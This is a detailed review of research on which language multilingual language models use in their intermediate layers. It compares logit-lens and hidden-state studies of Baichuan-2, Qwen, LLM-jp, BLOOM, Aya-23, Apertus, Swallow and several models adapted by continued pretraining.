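*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) also cites the Baichuan-2 report, but describes the training data as a balanced mix of English and Chinese. If Chinese was the most common language, the reversal is what the training-share claim predicts. If the two languages had equal shares, the claim predicts no single anchor, and a Chinese anchor would need another explanation. If English was slightly ahead, Baichuan-2 would be a counterexample.

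The safest conclusion is that greatly increasing the amount of Chinese in the training data, together with a vocabulary that suits it, can bring Chinese into the middle layers. We can't tell from Baichuan-2 whether Chinese has to be the most common language for this to happen until someone establishes the language shares of its training data. Yang and colleagues announced the release of intermediate versions of the model, trained on 200 billion to 2.6 trillion tokens. Running the same calculation on those versions would show when Chinese first appeared in the middle layers, even without the shares.

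### English and Chinese words in two vision-language models

Ananthram and colleagues studied whether models that describe images have a Western outlook, but they also applied the logit lens to Llama-2 and Baichuan-2. They connected the 7-billion-parameter chat version of each model to CLIP, a network that encodes images. They trained three versions of each combination, on image descriptions and instructions in English, Chinese or a mix of both. The Chinese examples were machine translations of the English ones. The training added small matrices to the language models and kept their original weights fixed.

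For the lens test, they used artworks from ArtELingo, a collection in which English and Chinese speakers label the emotion each work evokes. They chose works that most English-speaking annotators had labeled with a positive emotion and most Chinese-speaking annotators with a negative one, or the reverse. At every layer, they kept only tokens with a lens probability above 40%, matched each to the most frequent Wikipedia word containing it, and counted the English and Chinese words. Some of the counts are below, with English first.

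| Layer | Llama-2, Chinese version | Baichuan-2, English version | Baichuan-2, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25,341 / 0 | 1,641 / 21 | 983 / 14 |
| 22 | 42,098 / 0 | 13,039 / 80 | 8,514 / 1,155 |
| 24 | 44,809 / 0 | 26,892 / 19 | 11,361 / 4,925 |
| 26 | 46,590 / 0 | 46,871 / 1 | 17,342 / 10,140 |
| 28 | 42,260 / 4 | 47,456 / 0 | 15,377 / 9,684 |
| 32 | 41,390 / 1 | 32,156 / 0 | 3,378 / 2,591 |
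| 33 | 51,387 / 135 | 70,039 / 0 | 22,363 / 12,905 |

(Both networks have 32 layers, so the numbering probably starts with the state before the first layer.)

Ananthram and colleagues emphasize that Llama-2's hidden states decode almost exclusively to English, even in the version that writes Chinese, whereas Baichuan-2's decode to both English and Chinese. Wu and colleagues also found more Chinese in Baichuan-2's intermediate layers.

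But the counts fit poorly with a Chinese anchor. English words outnumber Chinese ones at every layer of Baichuan-2 where the test finds any words. In the Chinese version, Chinese makes up 1% of the words at layer 20, 12% at layer 22 and 37% at layer 26, so English appears first and Chinese increases in later layers, much as in Llama-2. A Chinese anchor should be most visible in the English version, the closest counterpart to giving Baichuan-2 English sentences, but that version yields hardly any Chinese. Even at layer 21, where Chinese is most frequent, there are only 120 Chinese words to 5,782 English ones.

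There are good reasons not to take these counts at face value, and the most important is in the last row. A model that writes fluent Chinese should have mostly Chinese tokens after its final layer, but the test finds 51,387 English words and 135 Chinese ones for Llama-2, and almost twice as many English words as Chinese ones for Baichuan-2. The counts must therefore include positions other than those where the models write their answers. Ananthram and colleagues say that they extracted the hidden states for the images. If these include positions inside the image, the model has no Chinese or English text to continue there, and the test would show which words lie near the hidden state for a piece of a painting rather than the latent language of a text.

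The 40% threshold could also undercount Chinese. If the lens gives 花 30%, two longer Chinese words for flowers 25% and 20%, and "flower" 25%, then three quarters of the probability is Chinese, and Wu and colleagues' calculation would count it that way. But the threshold would discard all four tokens. A vocabulary with many long Chinese phrases makes such splits more likely, although English has near-synonyms too.

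In the English version of Baichuan-2, only 111 words pass the threshold at layer 16, compared with 46,871 at layer 26. The lens therefore spreads its probability thinly in the first half of the network, at least for images. Wu and colleagues found that the dominant language was most prominent in the early to middle layers. If the lens spreads probability just as thinly there for text, the composition of the vocabulary would influence their result most in those layers.

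Ananthram and colleagues also tested whether the decoded words resemble what people wrote about the paintings. For each layer, they divided the words' average similarity to the English-speaking annotators' explanations by their average similarity to the Chinese-speaking annotators'. In the Chinese versions at layer 26, this ratio was 1.32 for Llama-2 and 1.23 for Baichuan-2. Both models' words were therefore closer to the English explanations, though Baichuan-2's were less so. English words may well resemble English explanations more just because they share a language, so the ratio is hard to separate from the word counts.

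The models differ most clearly in their answers. On the paintings where English and Chinese speakers disagreed, the Llama-2 model with Chinese prompts scored 2.47 times as high against the English speakers' labels as against the Chinese speakers'. For Baichuan-2 the ratio was 1.23. With English prompts, the ratios were 3.45 for Llama-2 and 2.71 for Baichuan-2. More Chinese text in training apparently gave Baichuan-2 more of the associations that Chinese speakers have. That could happen whether its intermediate layers are closer to Chinese words, English words or neither.

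### Qwen

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, may not be a mainly Chinese case. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes its training data as multilingual, with a significant portion in English and Chinese.

English may be well ahead of Chinese in Qwen's training data. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the share of each language in the training data of widely used open models from text the models generated without a prompt. They generated 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens from each model and identified the language of each text automatically. They found a strong bias towards English, even in models designed to be multilingual. They also used these estimates to work out how much Japanese text Qwen2.5 had processed, so the finding presumably covers Qwen.

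Their method has some support. For Llama-2, whose training-data shares by language are public, the estimated and published rankings of languages had a rank correlation of 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 13-billion version, where 1 means identical order. The correlation fell to about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct percentages. The estimate is still good enough to cast doubt on the idea that Qwen was trained mainly on Chinese, and it would be worth making one for Baichuan-2.

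The direct evidence on Qwen's latent language is brief. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and found no English in the intermediate layers, but they don't say whether Chinese appeared instead. The same technique did find English in Mistral-7B when the task was to label Chinese, Japanese and Russian product reviews as positive or negative in the language of the review, so it can detect English when English is prominent. The absence of English in Qwen1.5 could still mean that the model has a Chinese anchor, that it uses a neutral space, or that the lens doesn't work well on it. If English was also Qwen1.5's most common training language, only a Chinese anchor or a neutral space would count against the training-share claim.

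How well a model reasons in written Chinese is a separate matter. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, Takase and Honda report the following scores:

| Model | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.2 | 80.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 96.0 | 84.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.8 | 60.0 | 18.8 |

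Qwen's score drops less than the other two models' when the problems are in Chinese, but it still solves about 15 more of the 250 problems in English. Both Qwen models also score higher in Spanish than in Chinese.

The gap between English and Chinese is smaller in some Qwen-based reasoning models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 to imitate its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They made each model write out its reasoning in the language of the problem, cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for the answer immediately. Averaged over all cut-off points on MGSM, accuracy was 0.52 in English and 0.53 in Chinese for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.59 and 0.62 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 0.75 and 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter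 model. On harder competition problems, accuracy was higher in English at all three sizes.

None of these scores shows which latent language a model uses. Llama-2 can produce the right Chinese word after its middle layers have favored the English one, and a model could in principle write a whole chain of reasoning in Chinese the same way.

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models and concluded that the pattern suggests an "English-centered latent reasoning pathway". By latent reasoning they mean that a model has worked out an answer before writing it down, which could happen in any latent language or none. Part of their evidence comes from using the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. These rankings can show at what depth an answer emerges, and that this depth is similar across languages. They can't show which language the model's hidden states are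 closest to, because the answers are numbers, and a number such as 18 is the same in an English and a Chinese solution.

The rest of the evidence is that hidden states for other languages broadly align with those for English. The trouble is that this could also be true of a model with Chinese at its centre. Suppose there are eleven languages, as in this study. The hidden states for Chinese have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with those for each of the others, and any two of the others have a similarity of 0.81. Measured from English, the average similarity is

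(0.9 + 9 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.82

so every language looks well aligned with English. The centre only becomes apparent when one measures from Chinese and gets 0.9. A study that used English as its only reference would miss it. Finding the centre requires comparing every pair of languages, and finding the anchor also requires comparing the hidden states with output tokens.

Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, which included Qwen3.5, are somewhat better evidence, though not proof, that a recent Qwen model defaults to English. If Takase and Honda are right about Qwen's training data, the training-share claim would predict an English default, and Qwen would provide little evidence about models trained mainly on Chinese.

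## Models trained on two or more languages in comparable amounts

If training share determines the anchor, a model trained on an even mixture of languages should have no single anchor. Few models come close to an even mixture. *LLM-jp* (2024), by the Japanese research project that built the model of the same name, reports a 50-50 ratio of Japanese to English text. *Apertus* (2025) introduces a family of open models trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the mixture reserved for languages other than English. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) list the language shares for Lucie, which specializes in French, and Jais, which specializes in Arabic. The paper revises the 2024 comparison of Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp.

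| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp v2.0 | about 46% | 50% Japanese, the rest code |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese, 7.4% other |
| Lucie-7B | 33.3% | 32.1% French, 34.6% other |
| Jais, 6.7-billion version | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic, 11.6% other |
| Apertus | about 60% of the text | about 40% across all other languages |
| BLOOM | about 30% (unconfirmed) | no breakdown |
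| Aya-23 | not public | not public |

The percentages for LLM-jp v2.0 are based on *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), which gives partly estimated counts of 120 billion English and 130 billion Japanese tokens out of 260 billion. The developers give a total of 255 billion, rather than the 300 billion that Zhong and colleagues listed in 2024. The two languages are nearly equal on any of these counts. The shares for LLM-jp-3, a later model from the same project, add up to 101.8%, so at least one is slightly wrong.

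The figure usually quoted for English's share of BLOOM's training data is 30%, but Wu and colleagues only call the mixture "relatively balanced". If the 30% figure is right, English is well short of a majority but could still be the most common language.

Some "balanced" models were trained mostly on English. Apertus was trained on about one and a half times as much English as all other languages combined. Zhong and colleagues class Jais as balanced, although it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. Cohere made Aya-23 by training a base model to follow instructions in 23 languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* describes the base model's training corpus as balanced, but the corpus isn't public, so nobody outside Cohere can check. LLM-jp and Lucie are the only models in the table with documented, nearly equal shares of two languages.

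### What a balanced mixture could produce

There are at least three things that such a model could have in place of a single anchor:

- No anchor. The middle layers are neutral between languages, or stay close to whatever language the prompt is in.
- Several anchors at once. Two or more languages appear together in the middle layers, whatever the prompt.
- An anchor that depends on the target language. One language appears for some outputs and another for others.

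The last two fit the definition of an anchor only loosely, because an anchor is supposed to recur regardless of the input. They still differ from having no anchor, because the languages that appear come from a small fixed set and may be neither the input nor the output language.

Testing which languages anchor a model requires prompts in languages other than its main ones. If LLM-jp completes a Japanese sentence and the logit lens returns Japanese tokens in the middle layers, the model may have a Japanese anchor, or it may simply have stayed in the language of the prompt. When LLM-jp translates French into Chinese, any English or Japanese in the middle layers has to come from the model, because the prompt contains neither. If both appear, the model has more than one anchor. If only one appears, and the other replaces it when the model translates Chinese into French, the anchor depends on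 the target language.

### LLM-jp: an anchor that depends on the target language

Zhong and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLM-jp v2.0. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so they used a database comparing the two vocabularies to find two-character words that have the same meaning but are written differently, such as 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese ("principle"). They avoided single characters because these often have no definite meaning on their own. GPT-4 translated the words into English and French, and the researchers checked the translations. This gave 166 sets of four words.

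They used the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues. The translation and repetition prompts contained four completed examples, and the cloze prompts contained two. To score a word that takes several tokens, they applied the lens at a given layer to get the first token's probability, added that token to the prompt, and applied the lens at the same layer again to get the next token's probability. They then multiplied the probabilities, so a two-token word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.3.

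When the answer was Japanese, LLM-jp's middle layers favored Japanese, and English was nearly absent in the repetition and cloze tasks. In one French-to-Japanese translation example (*musique*), the lens also returned mainly Japanese, whereas Llama-2 passed through English. So LLM-jp does not always use English as an anchor.

In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese words were considerably more probable than English ones when the target language was Chinese, but English words were more probable when it was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that LLM-jp uses whichever of its two main languages is more closely related to the target. Swallow tended to show both languages.

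"Related" here must mostly mean similar in writing and vocabulary, since Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families. This similarity complicates the measurement, because some of the apparent Japanese could be Chinese. For example, Japanese 原則 and Chinese 原则 differ only in their second character. If the tokenizer splits these words into characters, a hidden state that favors the Chinese word will give 原 a high probability, which also raises the Japanese word's score.

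The lens output from the middle layers probably isn't all Chinese. In the revised paper by Zhong and colleagues, LLM-jp-3 translates the French *préparation* into Chinese. The correct answer is 准备, but in the middle layers the lens returned the Japanese word 準備, which has neither character in common with the Chinese one. The model apparently represents the meaning close to a Japanese word before it switches to Chinese. This example doesn't show whether it would do so if its vocabulary covered Chinese as well as it covers Japanese.

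Zhong and colleagues picked French because it resembles English and Chinese because it resembles Japanese, so their results also don't show whether LLM-jp has a default language when similarity favors neither English nor Japanese. Testing a target language that resembles neither, such as Finnish or Swahili, would show this. If the model consistently defaulted to English despite the even mixture, something other than training share would have to explain the preference.

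Averaging also makes it hard to distinguish several anchors from a single anchor that depends on the input. Suppose English and Japanese each have an average probability of 0.3 at some layer. Every prompt might give 0.3 to both, or half of the prompts might give 0.6 to English and the other half 0.6 to Japanese. The averages would be the same in either case. For LLM-jp, the averages differ between French and Chinese targets, so a dependent anchor fits it better. For Swallow, where both languages appear, the averages alone can't distinguish the two possibilities.

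### The source language also matters

The 2025 version of the study covers every combination of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target language, with repetition as the task when the two are the same. In LLM-jp-3, a source language closer to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in the earlier middle layers, and a target language closer to Japanese raised it in the later middle layers. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade". As they describe it, when the model translates from French to Chinese, its intermediate layers would tend to move from English through Japanese to Chinese.

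This complicates the earlier conclusion. The target language determines which anchor appears in the later middle layers, but the source language has an influence before that. Researchers could therefore find English or Japanese in the same model on the same prompt, depending on which layers they examined.

Baichuan-2-13B, trained mainly on English and Chinese in undisclosed proportions, showed the same cascade. This is hard to reconcile with the reversal that Wu and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter version. When a model continues an English text, the source and target languages are both English, so a cascade would not explain why Chinese would appear in between. The two groups used different model sizes and different ways of scoring languages, and either difference could explain the conflict.

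Zhong and colleagues also ran cloze tasks on models that each specialize in one of four languages. LLM-jp-3, Baichuan-2 and Jais relied mainly on Japanese, Chinese and Arabic respectively, with only a little English, but Lucie occasionally gave English words a higher probability than French ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to English answers that are also valid French words. That may be right, but a real lean towards English would produce the same result for these words.

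Jais was trained on twice as much English as any other language, so the training-share claim predicts an English anchor. Yet on Arabic prompts, its middle layers were closer to Arabic. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the most common training language is always the anchor. But the prompts and answers in the cloze task were both in Arabic, so Jais could have stayed in the language of the prompt. The researchers also used machine-translated Arabic words that they couldn't check themselves, and they suspect this lowered the probability of Arabic answers. Translation between two languages other than English and Arabic would be a better test of Jais.

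### Japanese and American answers to the same question

The language in the middle layers might also affect the content of a model's answer. To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which mountain is highest. They asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded both answers. They then asked in Japanese about "our country" and tracked the probability of each recorded answer through the layers.

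When the questions were in Japanese, the American answer led through most of Llama-2's middle layers, and the Japanese answer caught up only near the end. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered English. In LLM-jp-3, the Japanese answer led from earlier layers onward. But when the questions were in English, all three models, including LLM-jp-3, favored the American answer. LLM-jp-3's associations therefore change with the language of the prompt.

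This result fits a model with two anchors, but it isn't independent evidence for them. The American answers were in English and the Japanese ones in Japanese, so a higher probability for the Japanese answer could reflect its language, its content or both. LLM-jp-3 was also trained on far more Japanese text than Llama-2, so it may simply have learned more about Japan.

### A different measurement of LLM-jp-3

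*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about LLM-jp-3 with a different method. It tested whether models perform worse when their latent language is unstable. The researchers had GPT-4o write fill-in-the-blank questions and answers about geography and culture in Japanese, English and Chinese, then answer the questions itself. They kept 2,000 questions per language on which the two answers matched. They then padded each prompt with text about the culture of a Japanese-, English- or Chinese-speaking region, filling 20% to 100% of the tested model's maximum input length, and told the model to behave accordingly.

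They applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers and used a language identification program to label the tokens. To choose a single latent language, they computed a score for each candidate *v*:

1. Take every pair of neighboring layers where some language other than *v* leads in the later layer.
2. Measure how much the lens distribution changes between the two layers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
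3. Average these changes, giving more weight to layers where *v* has a high probability.

The language with the lowest score counts as the latent language. For LLM-jp-3, the results across all combinations of padding language and length were:

| Language of the question | Combinations | Japanese | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
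| Chinese | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

LLM-jp-3's latent language was almost always Japanese for Japanese questions and mostly English for English questions. The latent language also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5's was English in all ten combinations with Japanese questions. For Chinese questions, LLM-jp-3's latent language varied with the padding. It was English in four cases out of five with English padding, but Japanese in three and English in two with Chinese padding. Chinese was the latent language only once, so for a third language the latent language was again usually one of the model's two main languages.

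These labels are less reliable than they look. A language that led at every layer would have no layer pairs to average in step 1, so the language with the lowest score isn't necessarily the one that leads most often. Single tokens are also hard to classify as Japanese or Chinese when they use characters the two languages share. Gemma 3 received the label Chinese in four of the five cases where both the question and the padding were Japanese, and some of the tokens counted as Chinese were probably Japanese. LLM-jp-3 answered at most 7% of the Chinese questions correctly, so its middle layers may not contain much of an answer to those questions in any language.

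The study also doesn't remove other differences between LLM-jp and Llama-2, such as the amount of training. LLM-jp v2.0 was trained on about an eighth as many tokens. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* lists Sarashina2-13B, which is the same size and was trained on 2,100 billion tokens, close to Llama-2's total. About 840 billion of those tokens were English and 1,050 billion were Japanese. If the prompts of Zhong and colleagues gave the same result on Sarashina2 as on LLM-jp, a short training run would no longer be a plausible explanation for that result.

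### BLOOM: a shared space with no visible anchor

BLOOM comes closest to having no anchor, since Wu and colleagues found mostly symbols and no clear leading language when they applied the logit lens to it. It was also the only model they tested in which a language other than English or Chinese sometimes ranked first, even though every input was in English or Chinese.

That third language's lead may be an artifact of Wu and colleagues' method, which divides a symbol's probability among languages according to how often each language uses it. When the lens returns mostly symbols, the leading language may just be the one whose web pages contain the most symbols.

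The evidence for a shared space in BLOOM comes from comparing the hidden states of English and Chinese sentences directly, so it doesn't depend on the lens. Wu and colleagues added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence because the models tended to switch to their main language after a complete sentence. The added phrase could make any two states more similar, including those of unrelated sentences, but translations were still closer to each other than unrelated sentences were.

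BLOOM therefore gives translations similar representations, with no sign that these lie near the words of one language. This matches the prediction for a balanced model. If English was the most common language in the training data, at 30%, that was not enough to make it a visible anchor. However, the logit lens is known to work poorly on BLOOM, so it could miss an English anchor. A measurement that doesn't rely on output tokens would be more useful for BLOOM than for any other model in this section.

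### Aya-23: other languages alongside English

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* tests whether a multilingual model activates several related languages instead of a single pivot language. The researchers used Dumas and colleagues' word translation prompts in 13 languages, with five completed examples per prompt and 54 pairs of source and target languages. At each layer of Aya-23-8B, they added up the lens probabilities of all synonyms of the answer in each language, ignoring probabilities below 0.1.

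When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, English dominated most layers on the same task, few other languages had noticeable probability, and Chinese appeared only near the end. But English was also the strongest language in Aya-23's middle layers, and related languages appeared alongside it.

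The broader statistical comparison is less informative. For each language, the researchers computed the area under its probability curve across the layers and tested whether the areas differed between models. To allow for the number of tests, they required a p-value below 0.05 / (13 × 3) = 0.0013. They report differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 for 8 of the 13 languages but name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian.

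An area over all layers includes the last ones, where the model is about to produce its answer. Suppose neither model has any Russian in its middle layers, but Aya-23 gives the correct Russian word a probability of 0.8 in the last five layers and Llama 3.1 gives it 0.5. The areas differ by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 even though the middle layers are identical. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so it may well give its final answers in these languages lower probabilities. The test can't distinguish these lower probabilities from a difference in latent language.

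The study showed that the target language matters more than the source language. Across its three models, using a language as the output changed the areas for 12 of the 13 languages, while using it as the input changed them for 7. The final layers presumably also contribute to this gap, since the output language has to appear there.

Japanese appearing in an English-to-Chinese translation may again reflect characters that Japanese and Chinese share. The researchers acknowledge that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese words probably remained in the data. Italian appearing in a Chinese-to-Spanish translation, on words that begin differently in Italian and Spanish, would be stronger evidence that related languages play a role.

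In a further experiment, the researchers fed Aya-23 sentences in which they had replaced some words with translations, and looked for neurons whose activity distinguished these mixed sentences from ordinary ones. Most of these neurons were in layers 27 to 31, with a peak in the last layer. The researchers suggest that most of the network may process text in a language-neutral way and separate languages only when it produces output. However, they concede that the neurons may respond to mixed text rather than to particular languages, so the result is weak evidence that the earlier layers are language-neutral.

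On the available evidence, English is Aya-23's main anchor, but other languages are more visible beside it than in Llama 3.1. The model could have several anchors of unequal strength. Without knowing each language's share of the training corpus, we can learn little from this about the effect of balanced training data. The result would support the claim that training share determines the anchor if the corpus was mostly English, but would count against it if English had only the same share as each of the other languages.

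### Apertus: little English despite a majority of English text

Bayazit and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, so the results can be compared directly. They built 16,146 translation prompts from nine languages: Arabic, Spanish, Finnish, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. In the results relevant here, English was neither the source nor the target language. Like Wendler and colleagues, they scored the correct word and its English translation by summing the lens probabilities of all tokens that could begin each one.

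In all three models, hardly any language was visible in the early layers. Llama-2 often still gave the English word a fairly high probability in later layers. The English word was less probable in Aya-23 and even less so in Apertus, where the target-language word also gained probability earlier and led more consistently.

The size of the effect depends on the task. When the models only had to copy a word, the language of the prompt reached high probabilities late in the network. When they had to fill a gap in a sentence, the peaks were lower and probability was spread across more languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. A copying test alone would therefore make any of these models look less dependent on English.

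Summing over first tokens makes the test fairer to languages whose words take several tokens, but it can count the same evidence twice. The token "fl" can begin both "flower" and the French *fleur*, so its probability is counted for both languages. Wendler and colleagues had removed words with this kind of overlap, but Bayazit and colleagues didn't exclude words for that reason alone. The double counting could inflate the probability measured for English when the target is French or Spanish, though it shouldn't when the target is Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Chinese. The choice of languages may also put Aya-23 at a slight disadvantage, because it doesn't support Finnish.

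Apertus isn't balanced, since about 60% of its training text is English. The simplest version of the training-share claim therefore predicts an English anchor, but this test shows at most a faint one. The target language becomes visible without a clear English phase before it, which most resembles what a balanced model with no anchor would show. The results fit better with a version of the claim in which the anchor weakens gradually, because English makes up 90% of the data in Llama-2 and 60% in Apertus, and its probability in the middle layers is also lower in Apertus.

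The amount of non-English text may matter as much as its percentage. Llama-2's developers identified only about 1.9% of its two trillion training tokens, or some 38 billion, as being in languages other than English. Bayazit and colleagues examined versions of Apertus trained on up to 4 trillion tokens. If 40% of those were non-English, the latest version had been trained on about 1.6 trillion non-English tokens, roughly 40 times as many as Llama-2. A model trained on that many may be able to go from a concept to a Turkish or Hindi word without passing near the English one, even if most of its training text is English.

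## Whether further training on a new language changes the anchor

Comparing a model before and after further training on a new language leaves fewer other differences than comparing unrelated models. A team at the Tokyo Institute of Technology made Swallow by training Llama-2, which has an English anchor, further on mostly Japanese text. If a language's share of the training data determines the anchor, English should be less dominant in Swallow's intermediate layers than in Llama-2's.

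### What continued pretraining keeps and what it changes

Continued pretraining starts from a trained model's parameters, rather than random ones, and continues next-token training on new text. In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) kept Llama-2's number of layers and the length of its vectors but updated all of its parameters. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them.

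Developers usually choose continued pretraining to save money. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) adapted OLMo 2, an open English-only model, to ten languages used in Southeast Asia for under $12,000 of computing time. But Takase and Honda found continued pretraining in Japanese only about as cost-efficient as training from scratch.

Developers often add vocabulary too. Llama-2's tokenizer splits 猫 (cat) into three bytes, none of which means anything on its own. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese tokens to the original 32,000, which cut the number of tokens in their Japanese corpus by 56.2%. Each new token needs its own row in the unembedding matrix. They initialized each row to the average of the rows for the token's pieces under the old tokenizer, and training then adjusted it.

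Swallow's training data also included English so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. Of roughly 100 billion training tokens, 90% were Japanese, 5% came from English web pages and 5% from English scientific papers. Swallow's average score on Japanese tasks rose by about 7 points, while its English average fell by 2 to 5 points, depending on model size.

Including old data in the further training helps preserve a model's ability to learn from examples, as well as its English. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama-2-7B on Basque, with and without 20% English. The two versions predicted Basque text about equally well, with perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58. But on puzzles where a model has to work out a rule from a few examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers,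 the version with English solved 43% and the version without it solved 20%. Llama-2 had solved 45% before the Basque training.

The version without English also moved further from the original model. After 100 steps, its parameters were 7 times as far from Llama-2's as those of the version with English, and after 1,000 steps they were 15 times as far. Training on similar amounts of new text can therefore change a model to very different degrees. Elhady and colleagues didn't measure latent language, but their result suggests that the mix of languages in the last stage of training could affect how far an anchor moves.

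### Japanese beside English in Swallow

In a 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues tested Swallow on the same word tasks as Llama-2 and LLM-jp. When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers produced English, LLM-jp's produced mainly Japanese, and Swallow's produced both.

The tests with no Japanese in the prompt or the answer are more informative. On French and Chinese words, Llama-2's middle layers gave Japanese almost no probability, while Swallow's gave it a notable probability, though less than English. Since neither English nor Japanese was in the prompt, this is fairly good evidence that further training gave Swallow a second anchor without removing the first.

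An average over many words could hide a model that uses English for some words and Japanese for others. But in one example from the 2025 version of the study, Swallow was asked to translate the French *préparation* into Chinese, and its most probable tokens in the later layers included both the Japanese 準備 and the English fragment "prepar". Zhong and colleagues say that adapted models tend to mix languages in this way, whereas models trained from scratch on a balanced mixture tend to favour one language at a time.

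One result in the 2024 study was an exception to the rule that the more similar language becomes more prominent. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable with French as the target than with Chinese, the opposite of what similarity would predict. Zhong and colleagues suggested that Swallow's training text might have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but said this was difficult to verify.

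Another possible explanation is the source language. In the 2025 version, the source language influenced the earlier middle layers of both Swallow and LLM-jp-3. Swallow translates into French from Chinese in this test, so the Chinese source could be boosting Japanese. That wouldn't explain why LLM-jp didn't show the same exception, unless the target language has a stronger effect in LLM-jp.

Zhong and colleagues also studied how Swallow shifts from English to Japanese between layers. They gave the model translation prompts using 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms, each a single token in its vocabulary. At layer 26 of 40, the most probable token was usually the English word. When they added the average difference between the hidden states at layers 26 and 40 to the state at layer 26, the most probable tokens became Japanese. Most of this average difference was in a small number of the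 vector's 5,120 dimensions.

This resembles the second number in the toy model, a language setting that can change while the concept stays the same. It also suggests that, at least for these words, Swallow still passes through a state closest to English before switching to Japanese. The evidence is limited because Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the shift works on words outside the 30 pairs.

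### Total share against recent share

Swallow's whole training used 2,100 billion tokens. English accounts for 1,804 billion of them (85.9%), with 1,794 billion from Llama-2's training and 10 billion from the last stage. Japanese accounts for 92 billion (4.4%), with 2 billion from Llama-2's training and 90 billion from the last stage.

English led Japanese on the French and Chinese tests. Total share of training tokens, which favors English by a wide margin, therefore predicts the leading language better than share of the last stage alone, which favors Japanese nine to one. But total share doesn't obviously explain why Japanese, with 4.4% of the tokens, is prominent when Swallow translates French into Chinese.

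A compromise is to count old text at a discount. Suppose each of Llama-2's original tokens counts as much as *w* new ones. The effective amounts, in billions, are then

English = 1,794w + 10

Japanese = 2w + 90

Total share corresponds to *w* = 1 and recent share to *w* = 0. The two languages tie at *w* = 80 / 1,792 = 0.045, so English stays ahead as long as an old token counts for more than about a twenty-second of a new one. At *w* = 0.1, English leads by about 189 to 90, which seems closer to the Swallow results than either extreme. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *w* and the anchor may not depend on a weighted count. It does show that an English lead in Swallow is compatible with heavy forgetting.

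With its added vocabulary, Swallow's tokenizer needs only 43.8% as many tokens as Llama-2's for the same Japanese text, so its 90 billion Japanese tokens would have been about 205 billion under Llama-2's tokenizer. Counted that way, Japanese makes up about 9% of all the text and English still makes up about 81%, which raises the break-even value of *w* to about 0.11.

A single discount also doesn't account for when the old text appears during further training. When Elhady and colleagues included English only in the first tenth of the steps, the Basque model solved 43% of the rule-finding puzzles, about as many as when English was present throughout. A little English at the start protected this ability better than its share of the tokens would suggest. If an anchor behaves similarly, two models with equal total and recent shares of each language could still end up with different anchors.

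### Adaptations to Chinese, French and Arabic

The 2025 version of Zhong and colleagues' study adds three more adapted models:

| Model | Base model | Data in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Swallow-13B | Llama-2 | 90% Japanese, 10% English |
| ChineseLLaMA2-13B | Llama-2 | 100% Chinese |
| SambaLingo-Arabic-7B | Llama-2 | 75% Arabic, 25% English |
| Claire-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 100% French |

On fill-in-the-gap tasks in each model's new language, that language appeared in the intermediate layers, but most of the four models still relied mainly on English. This is a harder test for an English anchor than translation between two other languages, because the prompt and answer are both in the new language. Two of the models had no English in their last stage of training, so they should have had the weakest English anchors if only recent text mattered.

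Claire is the clearest case of further training on a new language. In translation and repetition tasks, the probability of French was low throughout Claire's intermediate layers and higher in those of Lucie, the balanced model. The overlap between the test's English and French words could inflate the probability of English in both models.

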